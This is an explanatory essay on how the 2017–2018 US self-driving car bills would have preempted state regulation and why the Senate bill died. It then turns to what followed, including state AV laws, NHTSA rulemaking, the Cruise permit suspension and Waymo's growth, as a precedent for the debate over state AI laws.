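# The 2017–2018 self-driving car bills as a precedent for federal preemption of state AI laws

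## Who regulates cars, and what the 2017 bills would have changed

Two 2017 bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, would have stopped US states from regulating how self-driving cars are designed and perform. The House passed the first, but the second never reached a full Senate vote and failed in December 2018. Since 2025, both sides in the fight over state AI laws have cited the episode because Congress was then considering a similar step, displacing state rules on a new software technology before federal rules for it existed.

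Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state or local law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules on a subject within its powers. It often does so with a clause that specifies what states may no longer do. Congress commonly adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws or lawsuits that the preemption clause does not affect. How much power a state loses depends on how courts read the two clauses together.

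### The vehicle and the driver

Traditionally, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, binding rules on how vehicles and their parts must perform, and orders recalls of defective vehicles. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*, a Congressional Research Service report (Canis 2018), explains that states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and regulate insurance. Manufacturers certify that their own models meet the federal standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it spot-tests some models afterwards.

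An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software can do the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. (The 2017 bills used the term "highly automated vehicle".) AVs are hard to place in the traditional division between state and federal regulation. A road test for a human applicant is part of driver licensing, which states handle, but the same test given to a car's software measures vehicle performance, which the federal government regulates. The House bill defined the driving task to include steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, most of which state traffic law had long governed as human conduct. Canis noted that when nobody is driving, states also have to reconsider how far owners, passengers, manufacturers and parts suppliers are liable for a crash.

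The preemption rule in force in 2017 dated from 1966 and is in section 30103(b) of title 49 of the US Code. Where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. The exception is that a state may set a stricter standard for vehicles it buys for its own use. Where NHTSA has set no standard, the section leaves states free to set their own.

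In 2017 no federal safety standard covered automated driving, so state rules on the subject had no federal standard to match. The Senate Commerce Committee warned in its report on the Senate bill, *American Vision for Safer Transportation through Advancement of Revolutionary Technologies Act* (2017), that NHTSA might need several years to write standards for AVs and that states could set up conflicting regimes in the meantime. The committee counted 15 states that had enacted AV laws that year and dozens of pending bills, some of which would have required driver controls, certain data recording equipment or all-electric power. Supporters of preemption called the prospect a patchwork, meaning differing state rules that a company must meet one by one. Representative Daniel Lipinski used the word in a statement supporting the House bill, the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research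 in Vehicle Evolution Act* (Congressional Record, 2017).

The Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimate is included in the Senate Commerce Committee's report, found that state and local governments were not then regulating the design, construction or performance of AVs. Several of the laws that Canis described made AVs easier to use. Florida let anyone with a valid driver's licence operate one, without requiring the operator to be in the car, and Tennessee barred local governments from prohibiting them. Congress was legislating mostly against state rules it expected, rather than rules companies already had to meet.

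Federal law was also an obstacle to self-driving cars. More than 30 federal safety standards mention a driver, and the Volpe Center, a research body in the Department of Transportation, found in 2016 that a car without a steering wheel and pedals would conflict with them. A manufacturer could ask NHTSA for an exemption, which is permission to sell vehicles that do not meet a federal safety standard, but in most cases for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Both bills therefore combined preemption of the states with looser federal limits.

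### The SELF DRIVE Act as the House passed it

The House bill, H.R. 3388, would have rewritten section 30103(b). The first paragraph of the new text barred any state or local law "regarding the design, construction, or performance" of AVs, automated driving systems or their components, unless the law was identical to a federal standard. The 1966 rule is similar, but under it a state loses power over an aspect of performance only once NHTSA has set a standard for it. Under the House bill, states would have lost that power on enactment, whether or not NHTSA ever set a standard. Until it did, the public would have relied on recalls, lawsuits and the existing standards for ordinary car parts.

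The savings clause preserved state laws on traffic and congestion, registration, licensing, driver education, insurance, policing, crash investigations, and safety and emissions inspections. A separate provision protected state laws on the sale, distribution, repair and service of AVs. A law on any subject in the first list would still have been preempted if it was "an unreasonable restriction" on the design, construction or performance of AVs. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so judges would have had to decide case by case how much of the states' traditional authority remained.

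Two Democrats on the House committee, Doris Matsui of California and Yvette Clarke of New York, worried early on that the bill did too little to let states and cities keep their roads safe, and Clarke wanted to remove the preemption section entirely, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill*. Both spoke for the bill on the House floor that September.

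The House bill gave firmer protection to common-law claims, which are suits that rest on judge-made law, such as a claim that a carmaker was negligent or sold a defective design. It provided that compliance with a federal safety standard would not exempt anyone from common-law liability, and that nothing in the section should be construed to preempt common-law claims. That provision does not mention suits under state statutes, so damages claims created by a legislature rather than the courts had weaker protection.

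In return for preemption, manufacturers took on several duties:

- They would file safety assessment certifications, with test results and other data showing that their vehicles were likely to maintain safety and work as intended. The Department of Transportation had 24 months to write the rule governing these filings, and manufacturers would send safety assessment letters until then.
- They could not sell an AV, or a car with partial automation, without a written cybersecurity plan and a written privacy plan. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the privacy requirement.
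- They would report to the government every crash they knew of that involved an exempted vehicle.

These duties were mainly to plan and disclose. The bill expressly barred the department from making testing or deployment conditional on its review of the certifications. NHTSA had to publish a plan of its priorities within a year and begin a first rulemaking within 18 months, but the bill set no deadline for finishing a safety standard for automated driving. It did set one for a rule on alarms that remind drivers to check the back seat for children, which the department had to complete within two years.

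The cap on exemptions would have risen from 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third. An applicant had to show that the vehicle or feature was at least as safe as the standard required, or as safe as ordinary vehicles. NHTSA could not have granted the new kind of exemption from most crashworthiness standards, which protect people inside the car in a collision, until a year after the department issued both the certification rule and the priority plan.

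### The AV START Act as the Senate committee reported it

The Senate bill, S. 1885, began with the same preemption language. In its 29 September 2017 alert, *Senate Releases Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Legislation That Pre-empts States*, the National Conference of State Legislatures called the preemption section identical to the House's and urged its members to lobby against it. Five days later, the Commerce Committee replaced most of that section by adopting an amendment that Bill Nelson, its senior Democrat, offered with the bill's sponsors, John Thune and Gary Peters.

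The new version tied preemption to a document. Every manufacturer bringing in a new AV would have to send the Department of Transportation a safety evaluation report describing how it had addressed nine listed safety subjects. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *American Vision for Safer Transportation through Advancement of Revolutionary Technologies Act* (2017), no state could regulate the design, construction or performance of an AV "with respect to any of" those subjects:

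1. system safety
2. data recording
3. cybersecurity
4. the human–machine interface
5. crashworthiness
6. the system's capabilities and limitations
7. behaviour after a crash
8. how the system accounts for traffic laws
9. the automation function, which includes where the car can drive, what it can detect and how it reaches a safe state after a malfunction

On paper, this is narrower than the House ban, though perhaps not by much. System safety alone covers whether the hardware and software perform as intended, and it is hard to think of a technical rule for AVs that falls outside all nine. The committee also dropped the House's long savings list and, with it, the "unreasonable restriction" test, keeping only the protection for state laws on sale, distribution, repair and service. State licensing and insurance laws would no longer have been listed as protected, but they would have survived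 because they do not regulate design, construction or performance.

The second change was that preemption would lapse, subject by subject, once a federal standard on the same aspect of performance took effect. The Senate drafters added this clause to section 30103(b) but left the 1966 rule in place beside it. A state that had been barred from having any rule on a subject could then have only one identical to the federal standard. *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, "AV START"* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2017) therefore overstates the states' freedom when it describes their laws as "no longer preempted" from that point. States might still have gained some room if the first federal standard covered only part of a broad subject such as cybersecurity. The 1966 rule would apply to that part, and a state could argue that it was again free to regulate the rest.

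The Senate bill's protection for lawsuits was broader than the House's because it covered both the common law and state statutes that give people a right to damages. But it was also less secure, because it began with the words "subject to" the preemption clause. A defendant could use those words to argue that the clause overrode the protection, an argument the House wording did not support.

The safety evaluation report resembled the House's certification. A manufacturer would submit it when testing began and again at least 90 days before selling the vehicle, with yearly updates. The department would publish it within 60 days, with trade secrets removed. The department could ask for more information but could not delay a sale based on the report's contents. A committee of outside experts would have had up to five years to recommend federal standards. Both bills excluded heavy trucks.

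In committee, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall also won lower exemption caps than the sponsors had proposed, and a separate Blumenthal amendment required the enlarged exemptions to end within ten years.

| Vehicles per manufacturer | House bill | Senate bill as introduced | Senate bill as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 25,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Second year | 50,000 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
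| Third year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Fourth year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

After four years under an exemption, a manufacturer could have petitioned under the reported Senate bill to go above 80,000.

### Three state rules under both texts

Suppose a state required every AV on its roads to have a steering wheel. Under 2017 law, the state had a good legal case for such a rule, and state bills of this kind were among the Senate Commerce Committee's reasons for acting. The House bill would have preempted the rule because a steering wheel is a matter of design, no federal standard for AVs matches the rule, and nothing on the savings list covers it. The Senate bill would almost certainly have preempted it too, because the state would presumably defend the wheel as a backup for failing software, which is a matter of system safety. The committee also appeared to oppose such requirements.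 Blumenthal proposed a federal requirement for a human behind the wheel and a manual override, but withdrew it after Thune and Nelson attacked the idea of mandatory drivers in driverless cars.

A rule that a company must hold a state licence to run a robotaxi (driverless taxi) service is harder to classify. If the licence requires only insurance, a local contact for the police and a fee, it survives under either bill, because none of these requirements concerns how the car is built or how it drives. If the state instead grants the licence only to companies whose cars have driven a set distance without a software failure, either side could win under the House bill. The state would cite the word "licensing" on the savings list. The company would answer that the word, listed between registration and driving education, means licences for drivers, and that the condition is in any case an unreasonable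 restriction on performance. Under the Senate bill the company has the better argument, because the condition regulates performance on a listed subject and the bill has no savings list.

An ordinary speed limit would survive both bills. The House bill expressly preserves traffic laws, and a limit on all cars hardly restricts the design of AVs. The Senate bill has no such provision, and read literally it might preempt speed limits, because a car's speed is part of its performance. But the committee explained in its report that "performance" excludes compliance with state and local traffic laws. A committee report guides courts but does not bind them. The eighth subject of the safety evaluation report also requires manufacturers to describe how their cars take account of traffic laws, which makes sense only if those laws still apply. A special limit for AVs alone, such as 25 miles an hour,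 would be arguable under either bill, because it is a traffic rule in form but targets one technology and controls how that technology performs.

### The votes of 2017

Few members objected at the time. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 54–0 for the bill on 27 July 2017 (LegiScan, *US HB3388*, 2017). Robert Latta, the Ohio Republican who managed it, told the House that the bill's drafters had held more than 300 meetings with carmakers, technology companies, disability groups, state transportation officials and others. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 6 September, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and limits debate to 40 minutes.

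The agreement was real but came with reservations. Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who negotiated the text with Latta, told the House that neither of them would have written this bill alone. According to the Congressional Record, she also said that work remained on the division of roles between federal, state and local government, and on access to the courts. Associations of state governments had sent letters in July and again the day before the vote. The House voted by voice, so there is no record of who was for or against the bill.

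The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on 4 October, also by voice vote, after accepting 26 amendments from both parties in a single package. The Eno Center for Transportation called the session "rather anticlimactic" and expected the most contentious fight to come when the two chambers had to reconcile their preemption clauses.

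## Why the Senate bill died in 2018

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the AV START Act in October 2017 with no recorded opposition, but the bill died fourteen months later without a floor vote. A few Democratic senators blocked it from passing by unanimous consent, and the Republican leadership never set aside the floor time needed to pass it otherwise. The sponsors then tried twice to attach it to larger legislation and failed both times.

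### How one senator could stop the bill

The Senate can pass or schedule a bill quickly by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request by objecting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate*. A hold is a senator's advance warning of an objection. To check for objections, party staff "hotline" the bill by asking every office whether its senator would object if the request came that day, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *AV Bills Are Gathering Momentum Once Again* (2017).

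The slow route is a floor debate, which 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end before a contested bill can pass. Kulisch estimated in Automotive News in early 2018 that a stand-alone vote on AV START could take up to a week of Senate time. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, had little floor time to spare, because confirming a single nominee could take 30 hours of debate. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018), he refused to bring up bills outside a short must-pass list unless senators first agreed to limit debate. That agreement needed unanimous consent, so in practice a single hold blocked the slow route too.

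In November 2017 John Thune, the committee's Republican chairman, asked senators to let the bill pass by unanimous consent. One Republican and several Democrats placed holds, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). The Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, feared that the bill would override state franchise laws for car dealers, and he appears to have withdrawn his hold once the sponsors addressed his concern. The Democrats kept their holds, and Dianne Feinstein of California said she did not want "untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways". Meanwhile, a tax bill, government funding and an $81.2 billion disaster relief bill took up the floor time before the holiday recess.

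*Self-Driving Car Safety Legislation Stalls in The Senate* (McKinnon, 2018) names three senators who had holds on the bill by February: Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Blumenthal thought the bill did too little to protect drivers, passengers and pedestrians, and Markey wanted standards on cyberattacks and privacy. The industry was not yet worried. Paul Hemmersbaugh, General Motors' chief counsel for AVs, told McKinnon that the bill had overwhelming support in the full Senate, and Thune said it would become law even if that took a floor debate.

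Gary Peters, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, later blamed its trouble in the Senate on how quickly the House had acted. He told Laing (2018), in *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate*, that after the House passed its bill unanimously, senators realised the legislation was moving and decided they had better get involved.

### What state officials wanted

State officials had complained about the House bill, but they did not lead the opposition. In the summer of 2017, five associations representing governors, legislatures and state transport, licensing and road safety officials wrote to the House committee. In their letter, which the National Governors Association posted as *SELF DRIVE Act*, they accepted that vehicle safety standards were a federal matter but objected that the bill also extended to vehicle operation and traffic safety. They also warned of a "safety vacuum", because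 the bill would have stopped both federal and state governments from demanding safety assurances from manufacturers.

The Senate committee's rewrite satisfied much of this. In November, nine associations, now including groups representing mayors, counties and cities, sent a letter, which the National Governors Association posted as *AV START Act*. They wrote that the bill "appropriately establishes federal preemption" by confining it to the subjects of the safety evaluation report. They asked for only one drafting change, a definition of "performance" that excluded obeying traffic laws, so that nobody could read the bill as overriding speed limits.

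Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan* lists the governors' association and the League of Cities among groups "primed to oppose the bill". This is misleading because both had signed the November letter. The associations did harden their position in the next Congress, calling further preemption unnecessary.

### The letter of 14 March and the Tempe crash

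On 14 March 2018 Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey, joined by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Tom Udall of New Mexico, wrote to Thune and Peters. They objected mainly that the bill "indefinitely preempts" state and local safety rules even if federal standards are never issued (Office of Senator Tom Udall, 2018).

The five asked the sponsors to put a sunset on preemption rather than drop it, so that it would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. They said they respected the need for an interim framework while the technology was too immature for specific federal standards. They argued that a sunset would encourage companies to work with federal regulators and keep the standards on a firm timetable. Once finished, the standards would displace state rules in the usual way.

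The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered that the bill already had a sunset, because preemption on each subject would end once a federal standard took effect. But the senators were worried that no standard would come, in which case preemption would never have ended. The institute had a better argument about timing. Its paper *Debunking the Dilatory Objections to the AV START Act* put the average time to develop a federal safety standard at around a decade and noted that engineering bodies had published very few AV standards for NHTSA to adopt. The institute argued that a patchwork of state rules would be at least as harmful in five or ten years, so a fixed end date would only postpone the damage. In effect, the two sides disagreed about whether states should lose the power to act or companies should face different rules in different places if the federal government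 was slow.

Four days after the letter, on the night of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that Uber's software was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents.)

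The next day, safety and consumer groups asked the committee's leaders to delay the bill until the NTSB had finished investigating both this crash and one in January, when a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in California. In their letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), they also argued that states should keep their powers until federal standards existed. The delay would have killed the bill, because the NTSB did not meet to determine the cause of the Tempe crash until November 2019 (METRO Magazine, *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash*, 2019), eleven months after the bill died. Thune, by contrast, said Herzberg's death showed that Congress needed to update the rules and direct manufacturers to address safety (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

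### Forced arbitration

A second dispute concerned forced arbitration clauses, contract terms that require customers to take future claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The committee's bill protected injured people's right to sue, but this would help little if a passenger had already signed that right away. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Lack of consumer protection in AV START from forced arbitration clauses* (2 March 2018), consumer groups asked the committee to ban these clauses in contracts to buy or lease AVs.

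AVs made the issue more pressing because they would bring manufacturers into direct contact with customers. People usually buy cars from dealers, but many would ride in AVs by accepting the terms of an app, possibly one run by the manufacturer. Ten Democratic senators led by Richard Blumenthal made this argument in a letter to manufacturers, reproduced by his office in *Ten Senators Seek Information from Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*. CNN (2018) reported that the letter went to 60 companies on the Thursday after the Tempe crash. The senators noted speculation that Uber could have invoked its app's terms even against a pedestrian, had she been an Uber customer. They asked each company to promise not to do so.

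The American Association for Justice, which lobbies for trial lawyers who represent injured people, made the same demand. The sponsors had not met it by the summer, when they considered attaching AV START to a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. Congress could hardly let that bill fail. About 70 groups objected that attaching AV START would cut off debate and amendments, according to the AASHTO Journal's *Debate over Rider for Autonomous Vehicles in FAA Bill Heats Up*. In September, Thune decided against attaching it, according to T4America's *Fundamentally flawed bill to govern automated vehicles springs back to life* (2018).

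### The December draft

On 3 December, with weeks left in the session, Senate staff circulated a revised bill. The changes appear line by line in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018).

The draft made forced arbitration terms unenforceable in claims for death or bodily injury related to an automated driving system. The limit protected passengers, bystanders and other road users, but did not apply to claims over privacy or a car that did not work. It bound only companies that made or controlled the driving system, so a company that only dispatched or rented out another firm's AVs could apparently have kept its arbitration terms. The limit would also have ended for each aspect of performance once a federal standard for it took effect. The Eno Center for Transportation saw this as an incentive for manufacturers to support timely standards.

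The draft removed the words "subject to", which had made the protection for lawsuits subordinate to the preemption clause. Under the new wording, nothing in that clause could exempt anyone from common-law liability. The draft also preserved liability under other state laws, except those that "directly or specifically" regulated an AV's design, construction or performance.

The state associations got their definition of "performance", which would exclude compliance with traffic laws and with state rules on "the operation of motor vehicles". Until then, this assurance had appeared only in the committee's non-binding report. The second exclusion might have given states more than they had asked for, since a state could argue that a rule about how software drives is a rule about operation.

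The exemption caps stayed the same, but the draft specified that they applied to each manufacturer. No exemption could last more than five years, and the Department of Transportation would review each one annually. Several of these changes answered requests in the March letter.

| What the five senators asked for | What the December draft provided |
|---|---|
| A sunset on preemption | No fixed end date |
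| Interim safety equal to current standards | Exempted AVs must match ordinary cars in overall safety, occupant protection and crash avoidance |
| Temporary, reviewable exemptions with caps per company | Five-year limit, annual review and caps per manufacturer |
| No interference with traffic laws | An explicit exclusion from "performance" |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Written company plans and further study, but no binding standard |
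| Privacy protection | Mandatory privacy policies, but no customer control over data |
| Safety reports for partly automated cars | Reports from their manufacturers |

The draft kept Blumenthal's ten-year limit on the enlarged exemptions but did not include the sunset on preemption that the senators had requested. Preemption on each subject would still last until a federal standard took effect, with no time limit. The draft required the department to publish a plan and begin writing rules, but it set no deadline for finishing a new standard on automated driving, and it let the department report to Congress that a subject did not need one. The two-year deadline for a final rule applied only to adapting existing standards that assume a human driver.

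After the draft circulated, negotiators were asking whether carmakers would accept a sunset on the law itself after five to seven years, Insurance Journal's *Current Congress Unlikely to Pass Federal Bill to Speed Up Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported on 13 December. The sunset would have forced Congress to revisit the subject in the 2020s, but the bill died within a week of the report.

### The last two weeks

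The American Association for Justice partly supported the draft on the day it appeared. In a letter quoted in Land Line's *Lawmakers get behind revised AV START Act for autonomous vehicles*, the group accepted the language on state-law claims and arbitration but took no position on the whole bill, which it had not yet been able to review. By Friday the group had read the rest and opposed the bill. It told lawmakers that several new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and road users, according to Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Thune told Courtney that the group's support was key to winning over most Democrats.

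That same Friday, twelve consumer and privacy groups warned that the preemption clause might also override state laws on privacy and data breaches, because data recording and cybersecurity were on the list of preempted subjects. In their letter, published by the Center for Auto Safety (2018), they noted that the draft's privacy section required companies to disclose their policies but gave customers no control over their information.

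Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey also said that week that they still had concerns. With the three senators' holds in place, the sponsors' remaining hope was to attach the bill to the year-end spending bill. The Eno Center for Transportation pointed out that three opponents could not necessarily stop a package that already had 60 votes, but the plan needed strong support from McConnell and the Speaker of the House.

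The House also had to accept a text it had not negotiated. Jan Schakowsky, the Democrat who had helped write the House bill, said the Senate draft fell "woefully short" on passenger safety, data security, privacy and accountability. She complained that the Senate had not consulted the House, and she opposed rushing the draft through on a must-pass bill.

Instead of the large spending package, Congress took up a short extension of government funding to February. The Senate passed the extension without the AV bill. "You can put a nail in that coffin," Thune said on 19 December (Dodge, 2018, *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*). The extension soon stalled in the House over money for a border wall.

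### Which explanation fits the dates

Reason presents the failure as a bipartisan consensus giving way to safety fears, which the Tempe crash amplified. The crash cannot have started the blockade, because the first holds came four months earlier and the five senators wrote four days before it. But it did strengthen opposition to the already stuck bill by giving safety groups a reason to demand delay and giving the senators pressing manufacturers on arbitration a vivid example.

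In *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute blames the trial lawyers. It says they took up arbitration as a consolation prize after *Epic Systems*, a Supreme Court ruling of May 2018 that upheld bans on class actions in employees' arbitration agreements, and that Democrats went along because they needed the association's money for the midterm elections. The trial lawyers may well have pushed harder after the ruling, but consumer groups and ten senators had raised the same issue in March, and the holds on the bill dated from even earlier. Meeting the demand on arbitration did not free the bill either, and Democrats were already criticising the December draft before the association reversed its position. The association's influence probably mattered most at the end, when the sponsors needed broad Democratic support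 to attach the bill to a spending bill, but they also needed a suitable spending bill, which the association's backing could not have supplied.

Preemption without federal standards fits the dates better as an explanation for the bill's failure. It was the first objection in the March letter, and the December draft did not resolve it. Christian Fjeld, a former Senate staffer, said that the preemption provision "proved to be problematic" after the committee vote, and that one concern was whether it sufficiently protected common-law claims (Hudgins, 2019, *Former Senate Staffer Reveals How Congress Can Pass an Autonomous Vehicle Bill*). The trial lawyers' complaint was therefore partly about preemption.

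Even with a sunset clause on preemption, the bill might have died. Feinstein doubted that the cars were ready for the road at all, and Markey wanted cybersecurity and privacy rules. Either senator could have kept a hold in place. Both objections stemmed from the lack of binding federal rules, which preemption made more serious by stopping states from filling the gap. The bill would not have died without some unresolved Democratic objection. Preemption was the most important one, but the record does not show that resolving it would have saved the bill.

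The bill's failure also depended on Senate procedure. Hemmersbaugh and Reason both expected the bill to pass if it reached the floor, and the easy votes of 2017 make that plausible, though it never got a Senate floor vote. The bill could have passed by unanimous consent in late 2017 if no senator had placed a hold on it. Because of the holds, it needed about a week of floor time, which McConnell never provided.

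## What happened after Congress failed to act

When the AV START Act failed, the 1966 rule stayed in force, so states could regulate automated driving until NHTSA set a standard for it. More than seven years later, NHTSA was still working on one. By then most states had passed AV laws, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in cities from San Francisco to Miami. Both sides of the preemption debate can cite this record, because nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown under a single national rule.

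### State laws

By February 2026, 43 states had enacted AV legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The count includes any law related to AVs, so it does not measure how strict the states are. The laws differ on whether companies may run a commercial service or only test, whether a backup driver must be in the car, and which permits companies need.

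California has one of the most demanding systems. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and then deploy driverless cars, and separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The commission also collects figures on rides, miles and collisions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed the commission's approval to expand into Sacramento and San Diego, and got it in August 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

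Texas began with much lighter rules than California. A 2017 law let cars drive with nobody inside if they could obey traffic law, recorded data, and were registered and insured. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Companies needed no special state permit until a 2025 law moved Texas closer to California's model. That law requires them to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service, and the state can suspend the authorisation.

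Other states have yet to open their roads to driverless services. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that bills to widen the use of AVs had stalled that year in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had opposed such bills over job losses, road safety and local control.

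### What NHTSA did with its existing powers

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order, issued under NHTSA's existing powers, applies to driverless cars and cars with partial automation. It covers more vehicles than the House bill's reporting requirement would have, which applied only to exempted vehicles. The Department of Transportation kept the order in 2025 but gave companies more time to report some crashes and changed which ones count. The order was due to expire in 2026, and NHTSA was drafting a permanent rule.

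Other disclosures stayed voluntary. Since 2017, NHTSA has invited companies to describe how they address safety. The AV START Act would have required similar disclosures. By March 2026, 33 companies had submitted descriptions, and 24 of the documents were public. NHTSA also investigated crashes and used recalls to get faulty driving software corrected, sometimes through remote updates.

NHTSA wrote standards much more slowly. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven NHTSA rulemakings on automated driving since 2018. By March 2026 the agency had finished one, a 2022 rule that adapted the crashworthiness standards to AVs. In 2020 it began work on a more ambitious project, a framework for judging whether a driving system is safe, and more than five years later it was still analysing the public comments.

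Most of the rulemaking in 2026 aimed to remove obstacles for manufacturers. In March NHTSA proposed adapting its standards on gear shifting, windscreen wipers and defrosters for cars without manual controls. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that it has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. But in July the government was also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, prompted by a series of mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Once complete, such a standard would displace differing state rules.

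This slow pace supports the concern of the five senators who asked in 2018 for a sunset. The bills might have made NHTSA work faster, but without a deadline for finishing a standard, preemption could well have lasted for years with no federal rule.

### Where driverless cars operate

By late October 2026, Waymo served 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 number, and was giving over 400,000 a week by February 2026. For California, Hubbard reports a more recent figure of 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, which is about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier.

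Waymo's fleet is still small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates for each city that add up to roughly 3,600 cars at the start of September, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its competitors' fleets are smaller. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of territory in five areas, a total about the size of Tesla's whole robotaxi zone in Houston, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

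Opponents of preemption can argue from these figures that state rules did not stop the industry. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* partly agrees, noting that the lack of a federal law has not been "entirely prohibitive" of growth. California is the best example, because Waymo has its largest fleet there despite the state's unusually demanding permits. But California is also Waymo's home and the most populous state, so the company had reasons to tolerate rules there that it might not accept elsewhere.

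Supporters of preemption reply that growth has been slower and narrower than it would have been under one national rule. Waymo served 14 cities in early September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, but they were in only seven states, none in the Northeast. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service also think that differing state policies make it harder to deploy AVs. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, mostly blames the lawyers who profit from crashes.

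State law is only one of the things that may have slowed driverless services. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Waymo halted its freeway service for more than two months that year. The 2017 bills also might not have opened New York to driverless services, because they left traffic law and driver licensing to the states, and courts would have had to decide whether a ban on driverless operation fell under either. The prediction that differing state rules would keep driverless services from growing large was wrong, but the record is not enough to determine how much those rules slowed them.

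### The Cruise suspension

The best-known case of a state regulator stepping in involved Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

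The woman was seriously injured but survived. Some accounts, including the Eno Center for Transportation's, wrongly describe the crash as a fatality.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had played or tried to play the full video to regulators, but connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff had not told the officials about the dragging, relying on the video to show it.

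On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct their software.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of a written crash report to NHTSA. It admitted in November 2024 that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The following month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. The suspension badly damaged Cruise, but it was not the only reason for the company's exit.

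If either 2017 bill had been law, Cruise could have challenged the suspension. A finding that cars drive unsafely is a judgement on their performance, which both bills would have barred states from regulating. California could have defended the second ground more easily, at least under the House bill, by arguing that honesty towards the regulator was a condition of a licence. NHTSA could still have acted, but its investigations generally take four to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service, whereas California suspended the permits in 22 days.

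Supporters of preemption can fairly point out that California's decision led one company to shut down nationwide, but the rest of the industry was not shut down. Waymo kept its permits, continued driving in the same city and has since grown several times over.

### Did the bills' failure cost lives?

If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more deaths. The largest set of evidence comes from Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that, compared with average human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

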